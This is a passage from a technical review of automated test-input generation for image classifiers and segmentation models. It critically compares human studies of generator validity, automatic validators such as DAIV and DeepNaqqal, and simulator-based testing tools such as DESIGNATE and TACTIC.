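A decoder tends to produce something like a real digit at every step, so a search in latent space can turn a 5 into a 6 without the image ever becoming unreadable. In their own human study, Kang and colleagues collected around 30 ratings for each altered image, and people placed SINVAD's images roughly midway between two classes. A judge who has to pick one digit for such an image will often not pick the original label, which fits SINVAD's 58% on MNIST. The 9% on house numbers is too low for images midway between classes, so most of these had probably gone well past the midpoint or had already changed when the VAE reconstructed the seed.

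Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD does worse because it lets the values inside the generative model leave the range that occurred in training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them within it. The ImageNet results support this, since both tools used the same kind of generative network, BigGAN, on that dataset. The judges found 4 of SINVAD's 10 undisputed images invalid and all 20 from Feature Perturbations valid. If the tools were equally likely to produce invalid images, all four would come from SINVAD less than 1% of the time. On MNIST, however, Feature Perturbations preserved slightly fewer labels than SINVAD. Keeping values in the normal range may therefore prevent meaningless pictures but still allow a 5 to become a normal 6.

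DeepJanus's results depend heavily on the drawing format. On MNIST, all its undisputed images were valid and 93% kept their label. Riccio and Tonella then used the same format for house numbers, reducing colour photographs to black-and-white outlines. This format suits a white digit on a black background, but it discards the shading that separates a house number from the wall behind it. Only 46 of the 76 undisputed images were valid, and only 4 of those kept their label of 5. The search method had not changed, so the poor results are mainly due to the format.

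### Later human studies

The closest follow-up is the study by Maryam and colleagues, which again gave every image two judges and an attention check, this time with 364 crowdworkers. It used one search algorithm with several generative models. Its validity percentages include the disputed images in the base, so they look lower than those of the 2023 study and aren't directly comparable. The share of all reported failures that are true failures can be compared:

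| Generator | MNIST | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD (VAE), 2023 study | 56% | 6% |
| Feature Perturbations (GAN), 2023 study | 50% | 28% |
| VAE search, Maryam and colleagues | 36% | 12% |
| GAN search, Maryam and colleagues | 44% | 18% |

The figures for Maryam and colleagues are for the larger of two mutation steps, because the smaller one produced only 12 MNIST failures from the two models together. They confirm that searches in latent space often produce images that no longer match their original label, much more often for house numbers. They also cast doubt on whether limiting the latent values is enough to preserve the label. This search clipped its vectors to the range that occurred during training, but about half of its valid digits and house numbers still no longer matched their original label.

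The follow-up qualifies the perfect ImageNet score of Feature Perturbations. Maryam and colleagues also used BigGAN to search for misclassified pizzas, but only 44 of 99 failures were valid pictures that still showed a pizza. For teddy bears, it was 23 of 85. Chance can't explain the gap, because a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%, but not with 44%. Maryam and colleagues changed BigGAN's input vector instead of the outputs of its early layers, and they tested a different network. Their judges could also choose from eight wrong classes that the network often predicted, while the 2023 study offered only one. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

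Other experiments had much better results with latent changes. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three crowdworkers labelled each of 4,800 misleading pictures made with StyleGAN, another GAN. The majority chose the correct class for 98.7% of pictures with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered noise, which controls fine detail. The pictures showed ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. These classes probably differ more than a 5 and a 6 do, and the noise changes were small, so the changes were less likely to move a picture into another class.

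A tester can also pull the latent vector towards the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this technique, called truncation, on a search with StyleGAN2. With w for the latent vector and w̄ for the average one, the new vector is:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If one of the numbers in the vector is 1.2 and its average is 0.2, setting ψ to 0.6 changes it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8. Unusual images become more typical, which should make them easier to recognise but also more alike.

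Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 border images for each setting and asked people whether each was a plausible example of its class. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of the 25 without truncation and 20 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17. The accepted MNIST digits also became less varied, as the average LPIPS distance between them fell from 0.19 to 0.15. The improvement wasn't steady, since people accepted 16 digits at ψ = 0.8 but only 14 at 0.7. With so few images per setting, the best value of ψ remains uncertain, but the results support Riccio and Tonella's advice to move carefully through the latent space.

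### How far the 2023 figures apply

The study used only 5s and pizzas, so its percentages are specific to those classes. A 5 can become a 6 with one extra stroke, while Kang and colleagues found that SINVAD rarely turned a 0 into a 1. The share of preserved labels would probably differ for other digits, and the difference between pizzas and teddy bears in the follow-up suggests that it also varies between classes of photographs.

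The ImageNet figures are also based on very few images. SINVAD's 83% label preservation is 5 out of 6 images. The house-number results are more reliable. If 6 of 67 valid SINVAD images keep their label, the true rate is likely between 4% and 18%, still far below DLFuzz's 50%.

Riccio and Tonella adapted several tools for the study. They modified DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network instead of disagreements between several, which meant assuming that the seed's label still held. They also gave SINVAD BigGAN for the ImageNet tests and had to retrain the GAN in Feature Perturbations for house numbers. These changes made the comparison possible, but a low score, most clearly that of DeepJanus on house numbers, may reflect a poor adaptation as well as a weakness in the original method.

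The classifiers were already old in 2023: LeNet for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for SVHN, and VGG16 for ImageNet. Testing newer classifiers would probably produce a smaller share of true failures, at least with methods that search near the border between classes. In the 2020 DeepJanus study, Riccio and Tonella found that even when people recognised a digit on a good classifier's border, they were less confident about it than about digits on a poor classifier's border.

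The paper defines a valid image as one that "human domain experts" can recognise, but its judges were crowdworkers. This hardly matters for digits and pizzas, since almost everyone is an expert in them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it matters more. SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in power-grid equipment, adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea to test whether its software would work in Canada. In one image, the snow is so thick that even experts couldn't find a defect by eye, which makes the image invalid. A crowdworker might still recognise the equipment and call the image valid, without realising that the snow hides details an inspector needs.

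## DeepNaqqal and the automatic detection of invalid images

A test generator can produce more failures than anyone has time to look at, so testers would like a program, called a validator, to remove the invalid images first. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, ran a validator on images from three test generators, and it rejected 42% of them on average. The rejected images often raised neuron coverage, the measure that the generators were designed to increase.

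### Invalid images and inflated coverage

The three generators were DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring the paths through an ordinary program. Dola and colleagues used them to test eight networks, four for MNIST digits and four for house numbers. The validator rejected every image from DeepConcolic. Of DeepXplore's digits, it rejected more than 90% of those with a covered patch but less than 1% of those with small blacked-out squares. It rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits on three networks and less than 1% on the fourth.

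One digit network had 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of them, and the first 100 invalid images activated 35. Together, the two sets activated 42, so the invalid images raised coverage from 69% to 81%. Part of this rise may come from doubling the number of images. Dola and colleagues don't report what another 100 valid images would have added. In the same test, DLFuzz's invalid images added no coverage.

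Across all networks, generators and four coverage criteria, invalid images covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of 96 comparisons. This figure overstates the problem, because 32 of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images to compare. In the published results for the other 64, the share is about 59% (27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz). Still, a tester who only wants high coverage has no reason to discard invalid images.

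### How a VAE can detect unusual images

A VAE accurately rebuilds only images similar to those it trained on, which makes it usable as a validator:

1. The tester trains a VAE on the same images as the classifier under test.
2. The VAE encodes and decodes a new image.
3. The validator measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the new one. This is the reconstruction error.
4. If the error is above a threshold, the validator rejects the image.

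The two best-known validators of this kind differ mainly in how they set the threshold. DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), the validator of Dola and colleagues, needs a second set of images that are clearly abnormal. For MNIST digits, they used small pictures of clothes. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

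Precision is the share of rejected images that are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal images that the validator rejects. Suppose five digits have errors of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and five pictures of clothes have errors of 8, 15, 18, 20 and 25. A threshold of 7.5 rejects all the clothes and one digit, so precision is 5/6, recall is 1 and F is 0.91. A threshold of 10 rejects four pictures of clothes and no digits, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F of 0.89. DAIV would choose 7.5. (Its actual score is a probability, where higher is better, but it chooses the threshold in the same way.)

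SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues developed in 2020 for driving systems, needs no abnormal images. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the errors on the training images. The tester decides what share of normal images the validator may wrongly reject. If that share is 1%, the threshold is the error with 1% of the area under the curve above it. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, or about 6 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. With so few images above the threshold, a fitted curve is more reliable than a direct count.

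DAIV separated digits from clothes with error rates below 1.5%. But the threshold that works for clothes may be wrong for the damaged digits that a test generator produces. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the new model rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, although the VAE had accepted more than half of them on every network. The 42% figure therefore depends on the choice of generative model.

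### How often DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people

Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on the images from their 2023 human study. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often a program would agree with people if it accepted every image.

| Images | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
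| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Neither validator did better on any dataset than accepting every image. On MNIST, people found 19 images invalid, and both validators accepted all 19. DAIV rejected 138 images that people had recognised as digits, and SelfOracle rejected 60 such images.

Most of these wrong rejections are due to the background. Every MNIST digit has a black background, but DeepXplore and DLFuzz can turn it slightly grey. People ignore the change, but a VAE trained only on black backgrounds reproduces the grey badly. The judges agreed on 99 DLFuzz digits and found them all valid, but DAIV rejected 59 of them. The 42% from 2021 is therefore better read as the share of images that differ from the training data, which is how Dola and colleagues define invalid images, than as the share that people can't recognise.

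On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite error and accepted everything, including four SINVAD images that people judged to show no real object, only an incoherent mixture of parts. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that a VAE learns many simple features, such as textures, and can rebuild almost any picture from them. For DAIV, they used photographs of celebrities as the abnormal images, but these contain many of the same features. The scores of the two sets overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

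These errors also matter if a validator guides the search. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, and the tool then found 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers from the same seeds. However, the same VAE was used to determine which images were valid, so the gain may be different if people judge them. Dola and colleagues also suggest placing a validator in front of a deployed classifier, so that the system returns an error for unusual images. Invalid images would then be useful for testing the validator. If the validator were DAIV, though, the system would probably reject many readable digits.

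### Training DeepNaqqal on human judgements

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, took a more direct approach and trained a network to predict human judgments. They used the 1,000 digits and house numbers from the 2023 study and added 480 new ImageNet pictures, which 96 crowdworkers judged. They kept only the images whose two judges agreed.

Training has four steps:

1. DeepNaqqal sets aside 30% of the images for testing, with the same mix of generators and of valid and invalid images as in the rest.
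2. It sorts the training images into groups, such as "invalid images from DeepXplore", and finds the groups that are too small. If a group has 20 images and the minimum is 100, it makes 80 more by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring existing ones. These changes are small enough that the human verdict should still apply.
3. It keeps a new image only if the classifier under test also gets it wrong, because the validator will have to judge failures.
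4. It takes VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and replaces the final layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid". Training adjusts only the new layers.

*DILLEMA* (2025) describes a generator that alters photographs using language and diffusion models. People correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of its images, but they judged only 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong to be valid. A validator that does well on all generated images may therefore do much worse on these failures. They are the images that a tester examines, so there is good reason to concentrate on them.

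### Comparison with six other validators

Maryam and colleagues compared DeepNaqqal with DAIV, SelfOracle, Deep SVDD and three multimodal language models. Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced, doesn't rebuild images. It trains a network to turn normal images into points that lie close together, inside as small a sphere as possible. With φ(x) for the point that represents image x, c for the centre of the sphere and R for its radius, the validator rejects x if:

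‖φ(x) − c‖ > R

For example, if the centre is (0, 0) and the radius is 2, it accepts an image at (1, 1), which is 1.4 from the centre, and rejects one at (2, 1), which is 2.2 away. Maryam and colleagues allowed up to 10% of the training images to lie outside the sphere. They included Deep SVDD because it had performed best in an earlier comparison by Zhang, Keung and colleagues, *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*.

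The language models were LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Each received an image and a written definition of validity, and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the results worse, because the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

These are the shares of test images on which each validator agreed with people:

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
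|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| Deep SVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal came first on all three datasets. Its large pretrained network was important for house numbers, where a version built on a smaller network reached only 76.9%. Deep SVDD did badly on ImageNet, probably because photographs of the same class vary so much that they form several clusters instead of one. GPT-5.1 was far too strict with some digits. It accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, all of which people found valid. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

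DeepNaqqal is far more accurate than the other validators, but its advantage over accepting every image is much smaller. Accepting everything would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on house numbers, two and five percentage points below DeepNaqqal. The MNIST test set has about 143 images, around six of them invalid. An accuracy of 98% means about three errors, so DeepNaqqal could have missed half of the invalid digits. The paper reports only accuracy, not how many invalid images each validator caught. On ImageNet, DAIV's 94.7% accuracy may just be the share of valid images, since it accepted every ImageNet picture in 2023.

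All the validators are probably less accurate on house numbers than reported. Maryam and colleagues left out the 27% of house-number images that the two judges disagreed about, and these are likely to be the hardest to judge.

### Results on unfamiliar generators

A tester may want to use DeepNaqqal with a generator that wasn't part of its training. Maryam and colleagues simulated this by training on the images from all generators but one and testing on the one they had left out. For house numbers, the results were:

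| Generator left out | DeepNaqqal | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| DLFuzz | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| SINVAD | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepJanus | 73.7% | 60.5% |
| Average | 81.9% | 81.0% |

DeepNaqqal helped with DeepXplore and DeepJanus, the generators that made the most invalid house numbers. With DLFuzz and SINVAD, it rejected more valid images than invalid ones. On MNIST, it averaged 96.0%, almost exactly what accepting every image would give, and on ImageNet it averaged 92.9%, one point below DAIV. Maryam and colleagues describe DeepNaqqal as the most stable validator on unfamiliar generators, which is fair compared with the other six, but the results give little evidence that it is worth using on a generator whose images are mostly valid.

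DeepNaqqal's lowest accuracy on MNIST was 84.3%, when it judged DeepXplore's digits after training only on digits from other generators. The reason is that DeepXplore produced 18 of the 19 invalid digits, which left only one in the training set. When DeepNaqqal trained on some of DeepXplore's digits and judged the rest, its accuracy was 98.0%. For DeepJanus's house numbers, the same change raised accuracy from 73.7% to 94.4%. These tests used fewer than 30 images each, but they suggest that a tester should label some images from the generator whose output DeepNaqqal will judge. Few may be needed, since cutting the full training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

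### Thresholds from human vision

A validator can also estimate how much a change affects what people see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, based theirs on visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of image quality derived from the statistics of natural scenes. VIF is 1 if the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the quality gets worse. Their measure of visual change is:

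Δ = 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise

To find out how much change people tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 people altered images for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. They grouped the images by Δ and looked for the value at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For artificial frost on ImageNet photographs, this value was 0.84. An image with a VIF of 0.25 has a Δ of 0.75, so it would pass, while one with a VIF of 0.1 has a Δ of 0.9 and would not.

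The thresholds don't apply to other kinds of images. On the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, the threshold for frost was 0.61, so a Δ of 0.75 would be too high. For JPEG compression, the threshold was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. A tester would need a new human experiment for each kind of image and task. The measure also works only for changes such as blur, noise and contrast, not for the new shapes that a search in latent space produces. Each threshold describes a group of images, so a particular image below it may still be unrecognisable.

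### Asking people only about uncertain cases

HiL-TV, the validator of Ghobari and colleagues, combines VIF with twelve other measures of how an altered image differs from its original. Some compare pixels, and others compare features inside a trained network. A small, fast classifier learns from these 13 numbers which changes are acceptable:

1. People label a small share of the image pairs, and the classifier trains on them.
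2. The classifier judges all the remaining pairs. HiL-TV accepts each verdict whose confidence reaches a set level, such as 80%.
3. People label a random batch of the pairs that are left.
4. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and the process repeats until no pairs remain.

Ghobari and colleagues tested this on 6,493 power-grid photographs with artificial rain, fog or snow, and on 1,574 distorted CIFAR-10 pictures:

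| Images | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% |

The overall accuracy includes the images that people labelled, which were all counted as correct. In the last row, the program judged only 17.9% of the images, so an error rate of 1% over the whole set means it was wrong on about 5.6% of the images it judged. In the first row, it was right on about 95% of the images it judged. The power-grid results are much stronger evidence for DeepNaqqal than the MNIST results, because only 54% of the power-grid images were valid, so accepting every image would have given poor accuracy.

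Using several measures also improved accuracy. Even without the repeated questions to people, the classifier was on average 4.6 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on VIF and 15 points more accurate than a threshold on a VAE's error. On the power-grid images, the VAE's error had a correlation of only 0.02 with validity. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that this VAE needed a design better suited to the photographs, which many testers would not have the time or skill to develop.

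### Valid images with a changed label

DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepNaqqal all check whether an image is valid without using its expected label. If a 5 has turned into a clear 6, each of them should accept the image as valid, and the tester still records a false failure. DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all of SINVAD's house numbers, most of which no longer showed a 5, and even a perfect validator would have removed few of them. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label, so most of the failures left after perfect validation would still be false.

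To check the label, a program would have to identify the digit in the image. The classifier under test has the same task, so a program that could do it reliably on difficult images would be a better classifier.

HiL-TV partly avoids this problem because it compares each image with its original. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, "valid" meant that people gave both versions the same label, "car" or "not a car". On the power-grid photographs, experts rejected an altered image if a defect had disappeared or a new one seemed to have appeared. HiL-TV therefore learned to predict whether an alteration preserved the label, as well as whether the image was valid. But Ghobari and colleagues tested it on weather effects and simple distortions, not on images found by searching for misclassifications. A few bright pixels that close the gap in a 5 turn it into a 6, but they would change most of HiL-TV's 13 measures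 very little.

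## DESIGNATE and the gap between simulated and real images

A simulator can avoid the problem of changed labels, because it draws each image from a description of the scene and can output the correct label with it. But simulated images look different from photographs, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. DESIGNATE, a tool from 2024, searches a simulator for difficult scenes and uses a GAN to make the images look more like photographs.

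### Why testers search over simulator settings

AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft, can render a street from any camera position. It also outputs a segmentation mask, a second image in which the colour of each pixel shows what is there, such as road, building or car. A generator that alters photographs relies on the seed's label still being correct, but AirSim computes a new mask for every view. The tester can turn the camera or bring other cars into view without labelling anything.

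A camera position is a few numbers, which a genetic algorithm can easily mutate and combine. DeepJanus can similarly mutate the points that define a simulated road to search for pairs of roads where the car leaves its lane on only one. The simulator records the car's position, so nobody has to judge whether it steered correctly.

### How often simulated and real tests agree

The fidelity gap is the difference between artificial images and those the model receives in use, to the extent that it affects test results. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured it with a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car and a simulated copy of the car, its camera and its indoor track. They trained three designs of steering network separately for the real and simulated tracks, and all six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. They then applied 19 kinds of corruption at five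 strengths to the camera images during driving, and rated each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track.

Of the 285 combinations of network and corruption, 58% were equally severe in simulation and on the real car, 27% were worse on the real car and 15% were worse in simulation. The gap was much larger for some kinds of corruption. With changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation, one network left the track for good on 6 of 15 simulated laps and 13 of 15 real ones. Adversarial attacks, by contrast, were worse in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and never worse on the real car.

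Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car, so passing in simulation is weak evidence that the real car will pass. The network's uncertainty in the simulator helped identify these failures. Repeating only the 42 tests where it was least certain would have exposed 21 of the 25. Part of the disagreement between simulated and real results may come from the networks rather than the simulator, because separate networks were used in simulation and on the real car.

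In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) again used a small car, comparing real driving with full simulation and two setups that combined them. They found that differences in what the sensors recorded affected the driving more than differences in how the vehicle responded to commands. Adding virtual obstacles to real camera images produced the closest match to real driving.

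Stocco and colleagues also found evidence that a GAN can narrow this gap. They needed to know how far the real car was from the centre of the track, which the car couldn't measure. They used CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs, to make simulated images look real. They then trained a network to estimate the car's position from the translated images, using the positions the simulator had recorded. On real camera images, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, on a track 52 centimetres wide. The translation had therefore kept the track in the right place, though this doesn't guarantee that a GAN will also preserve small objects.

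### Segmentation and intersection over union

The models in the DESIGNATE experiments perform semantic segmentation, which means that they assign a class to every pixel instead of one label to the whole image. The usual score for one class is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For cars, TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly marks as car, FP is the number it wrongly marks as car, and FN is the number of car pixels it misses. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly. The IoU is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200) = 0.73. Yet in an image of 100,000 pixels, the model would have classified 99.7% of them correctly as "car" or "not car". If the model misses the car completely, the IoU is 0.

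The same pixel error lowers IoU more on a small object than on a large one. If a car covers 40 × 40 pixels and the model marks the right shape one pixel too far to the side, the IoU is 1,560/1,640 = 0.95. For a distant car of 4 × 4 pixels, the same error gives 12/20 = 0.60. A search for low IoU can therefore succeed just by moving the camera away from the cars.

### One round of DESIGNATE's search

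Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, first tested DeepLabV3, a segmentation model that its developers had trained on Cityscapes. This dataset has photographs of streets in 50 European cities, each with a correct mask. DESIGNATE starts with randomly chosen camera positions and repeats these steps:

1. AirSim renders the view from each position, together with its mask.
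2. Pix2PixHD, a GAN trained on the masks and photographs from Cityscapes, turns the new mask into a realistic street scene. It doesn't use AirSim's own picture.
3. The model segments the realistic scene, and DESIGNATE computes the IoU for cars by comparing the result with AirSim's mask.
4. DESIGNATE measures how new the scene is. ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of features, and d is the distance between these features and those of the most similar image in an archive. The score is 1 / (1 + d), so a distance of 19 gives 0.05.
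5. NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that DeepJanus also uses, selects positions with low values on both scores, then combines and mutates them to get the next ones.

With 12 positions per generation and 100 generations, one run tests 1,200 images. As in DeepJanus, a new image that is too similar to an archived one can only replace it. Here, the new image must have a lower IoU to do so. The distance between images is based on features rather than pixels because turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel but leaves the traffic situation the same.

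DESIGNATE gives some images an accuracy score of 2, which the search treats as worse than any IoU, so it avoids them. These are images without cars, images in which cars fill at least 40% of the picture, and views from outside the road lanes. (The paper's formula penalises images within the permitted range of car pixels, but the text makes clear that the penalty applies to those outside it.) Another rule penalises suspected bad translations.

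### Results in the city

Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with several alternatives and ran each one ten times. The random baseline picks camera positions at random and uses the same GAN as DESIGNATE. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs. The third column of the table gives the score that a quarter of the images fall at or below, and the last column gives the median feature distance between pairs of images.

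| Method | Median IoU for cars | Lowest quarter | Distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.00 | 14.97 |
| DESIGNATE, searching for low IoU only | 0.67 | 0.00 | 12.83 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.68 | 12.90 |
| DeepJanus, simulator images | 0.74 | 0.59 | 13.21 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 0.76 | 12.11 |
| Random positions with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.58 | 10.99 |
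| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 10.11 |

DESIGNATE found harder images than random choice or TACTIC, and in at least a quarter of them the model didn't correctly identify a single car pixel. Searching for low IoU alone gave a lower median IoU than DESIGNATE but less varied images. DeepJanus with plain simulator images also had a lower median, but Attaoui and colleagues found that most of its failures involved distant cars only a few pixels in size, which hardly matter for driving.

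The translated images don't seem to be unusually hard in general. On the 500 real photographs that Cityscapes reserves for validation, the model had a median IoU of 0.82, and the lowest quarter scored 0.62 or less. The figures for random positions with the GAN are similar, at 0.85 and 0.58. DESIGNATE's low scores are therefore mostly due to the images that its search selected, which could be difficult traffic scenes or rare cases in which the GAN made a mistake.

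The diversity results are less certain. DESIGNATE's search tries to increase feature distance, so high values are partly a result of the method. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Attaoui and colleagues set the threshold for "too similar" to the median distance between 1,000 random images, which was 18, but the random images in their results are never more than 12.34 apart.

### TACTIC and the missing cars

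Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, developed TACTIC for networks that steer. It uses MUNIT, a GAN that splits a photograph into a content code, such as the shape of the road, and a style code, such as the light and the amount of rain. For each kind of weather, TACTIC searches for a style that causes large errors:

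1. It starts with a random style and makes a slightly altered copy.
2. It applies both styles to a whole set of photographs.
3. It scores each style by the average change in steering angle plus the gain in neuron coverage, and keeps the better one.
4. It stops after 100 attempts without improvement.

Finding one rain style took about 15 hours. Li and colleagues applied four rain styles to 5,614 photographs, which gave 22,456 images. One network changed its steering angle by more than 20 degrees on about 3,480 of these images, compared with 45 images for random rain styles.

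These changes count as errors only if the correct steering angle stays about the same in the new weather. Li and colleagues asked 34 people to compare generated images with real ones, and in 44% of the pairs the participants couldn't tell which was more realistic. When the images came from PreScan, a driving simulator, participants found the real photograph more realistic 86% of the time. Participants also named the weather in each generated image, but Li and colleagues didn't ask them whether the road or the cars were still there.

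For the comparison with DESIGNATE, Attaoui and colleagues used TACTIC to change the weather in 220 Cityscapes photographs to five different kinds. In rain and daytime snow, the median IoU was only 0.10. These images looked unrealistic and showed no cars, but the masks still marked the cars from the original photographs. Changing the weather had not preserved the labels, so the model was right to find no cars and these low scores are not true failures.

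The published summary for TACTIC apparently leaves these images out. The average IoU was about 0.79 in the other three kinds of weather and 0.10 in these two, which would give 0.52 overall, but the table reports 0.81. DESIGNATE's average was 0.54, so including all of TACTIC's images would have made it look slightly better than DESIGNATE at finding failures, because of the pictures without cars.

### A filter that depends on the model under test

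DESIGNATE has a similar problem, because its GAN may leave out a car that the mask contains. Attaoui and colleagues noticed that distant cars tended to disappear in translation. A person could see this at once, but checking every image during a search would take too long, so they used an automatic rule. DESIGNATE runs the model on both AirSim's own picture and the translated one, and rejects the translation if:

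IoU (simulator picture) − IoU (translated picture) > 0.1

They chose this rule because the model, trained on photographs, usually did better on the translated pictures. If it does much worse, the translation is probably faulty. They inspected 1,000 random pairs to find a suitable threshold.

Suppose the model scores 0.80 on the simulator picture and 0.30 on the translated one. DESIGNATE rejects the image, which is correct if the GAN erased the car. But the car may be clearly visible against a realistic background that confuses the model, and then the rule discards a failure that testers want to find. If the model misses every car in the translated picture, DESIGNATE accepts the image only if the IoU on the simulator picture is at most 0.1. The filter therefore removes most failures that appear only in realistic images, although finding these is a main reason for using a GAN.

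The rule can also accept a bad translation. If the model misses a distant car in the simulator picture and the GAN then erases it, both scores are 0 and the image passes. Some of the zeros in DESIGNATE's results may have arisen this way. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may not be fully effective, and they don't report how many accepted images people would reject.

It is also unclear whether the filter worked as intended. DESIGNATE's archive held an average of 721 images, of which at least about 180 had an IoU of zero. Under the filter's rule, the model must also have failed almost completely on the simulator images of those scenes. The version without a GAN searched directly for simulator images that made the model fail, using the same simulator and number of attempts, but only about 60 of its 1,190 images had an IoU of 0.21 or less. Either that search worked much less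 well than DESIGNATE's, or the filter let through images it should have rejected.

### Lower scores without a GAN on Mars

For the second experiment, Attaoui and colleagues trained a DeepLabV3 model to recognise terrain such as sand, soil and bedrock in Mars photographs from the AI4MARS dataset. They built their own Mars simulator and scored images by mean IoU, which is the IoU averaged over all classes. They didn't use the filter here because they saw no translated images less realistic than the simulated ones.

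DESIGNATE reached a median of 0.49, compared with 0.64 for random positions. The GAN made the results worse by both of the search's own measures. The version without it reached 0.32 and produced more varied images, with a median distance of 16.79 compared with DESIGNATE's 14.75.

Attaoui and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simulator's unrealistic images, which the model gets wrong even though it might handle the same scene correctly in a photograph. This is plausible, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. In the city, the version without a GAN scored higher than DESIGNATE, and the researchers took this as evidence that simulator images alone aren't enough to find the model's weaknesses. If both higher and lower scores are treated as evidence for the GAN, another measure is needed to tell whether it helps.

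A comparison with real photographs suggests that a gap remains even with the GAN. The model's median was 0.44 on the 966 real test photographs. Translated images from random positions were much easier, with a median of 0.64, and even those that DESIGNATE selected for their difficulty were slightly easier than the real photographs. The simulated scenes may contain simpler terrain, or the GAN may render terrain more clearly than a camera on Mars captures it.

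### Retraining on translated images

Retraining gives better evidence, because its effect can be measured on real photographs. Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 images from each method to the original training set, trained the model for another 100 passes through the data, and tested it on real images. These are the median scores, for cars in the city and for all classes on Mars:

| Images added | City | Mars |
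|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, further training only | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| TACTIC | 0.84 | not tested |
| Random positions with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DeepJanus, simulator images | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE did best in both settings. In the city, the improvement was largest on hard photographs. The 5th-percentile score rose from 0 to 0.34 with DESIGNATE and stayed at 0 with every other method. Most of the GAN's translations probably matched their masks. If the GAN had often erased cars, training on those images would have taught the model to see cars where there were none, and the model's scores on real photographs would probably not have improved this much.

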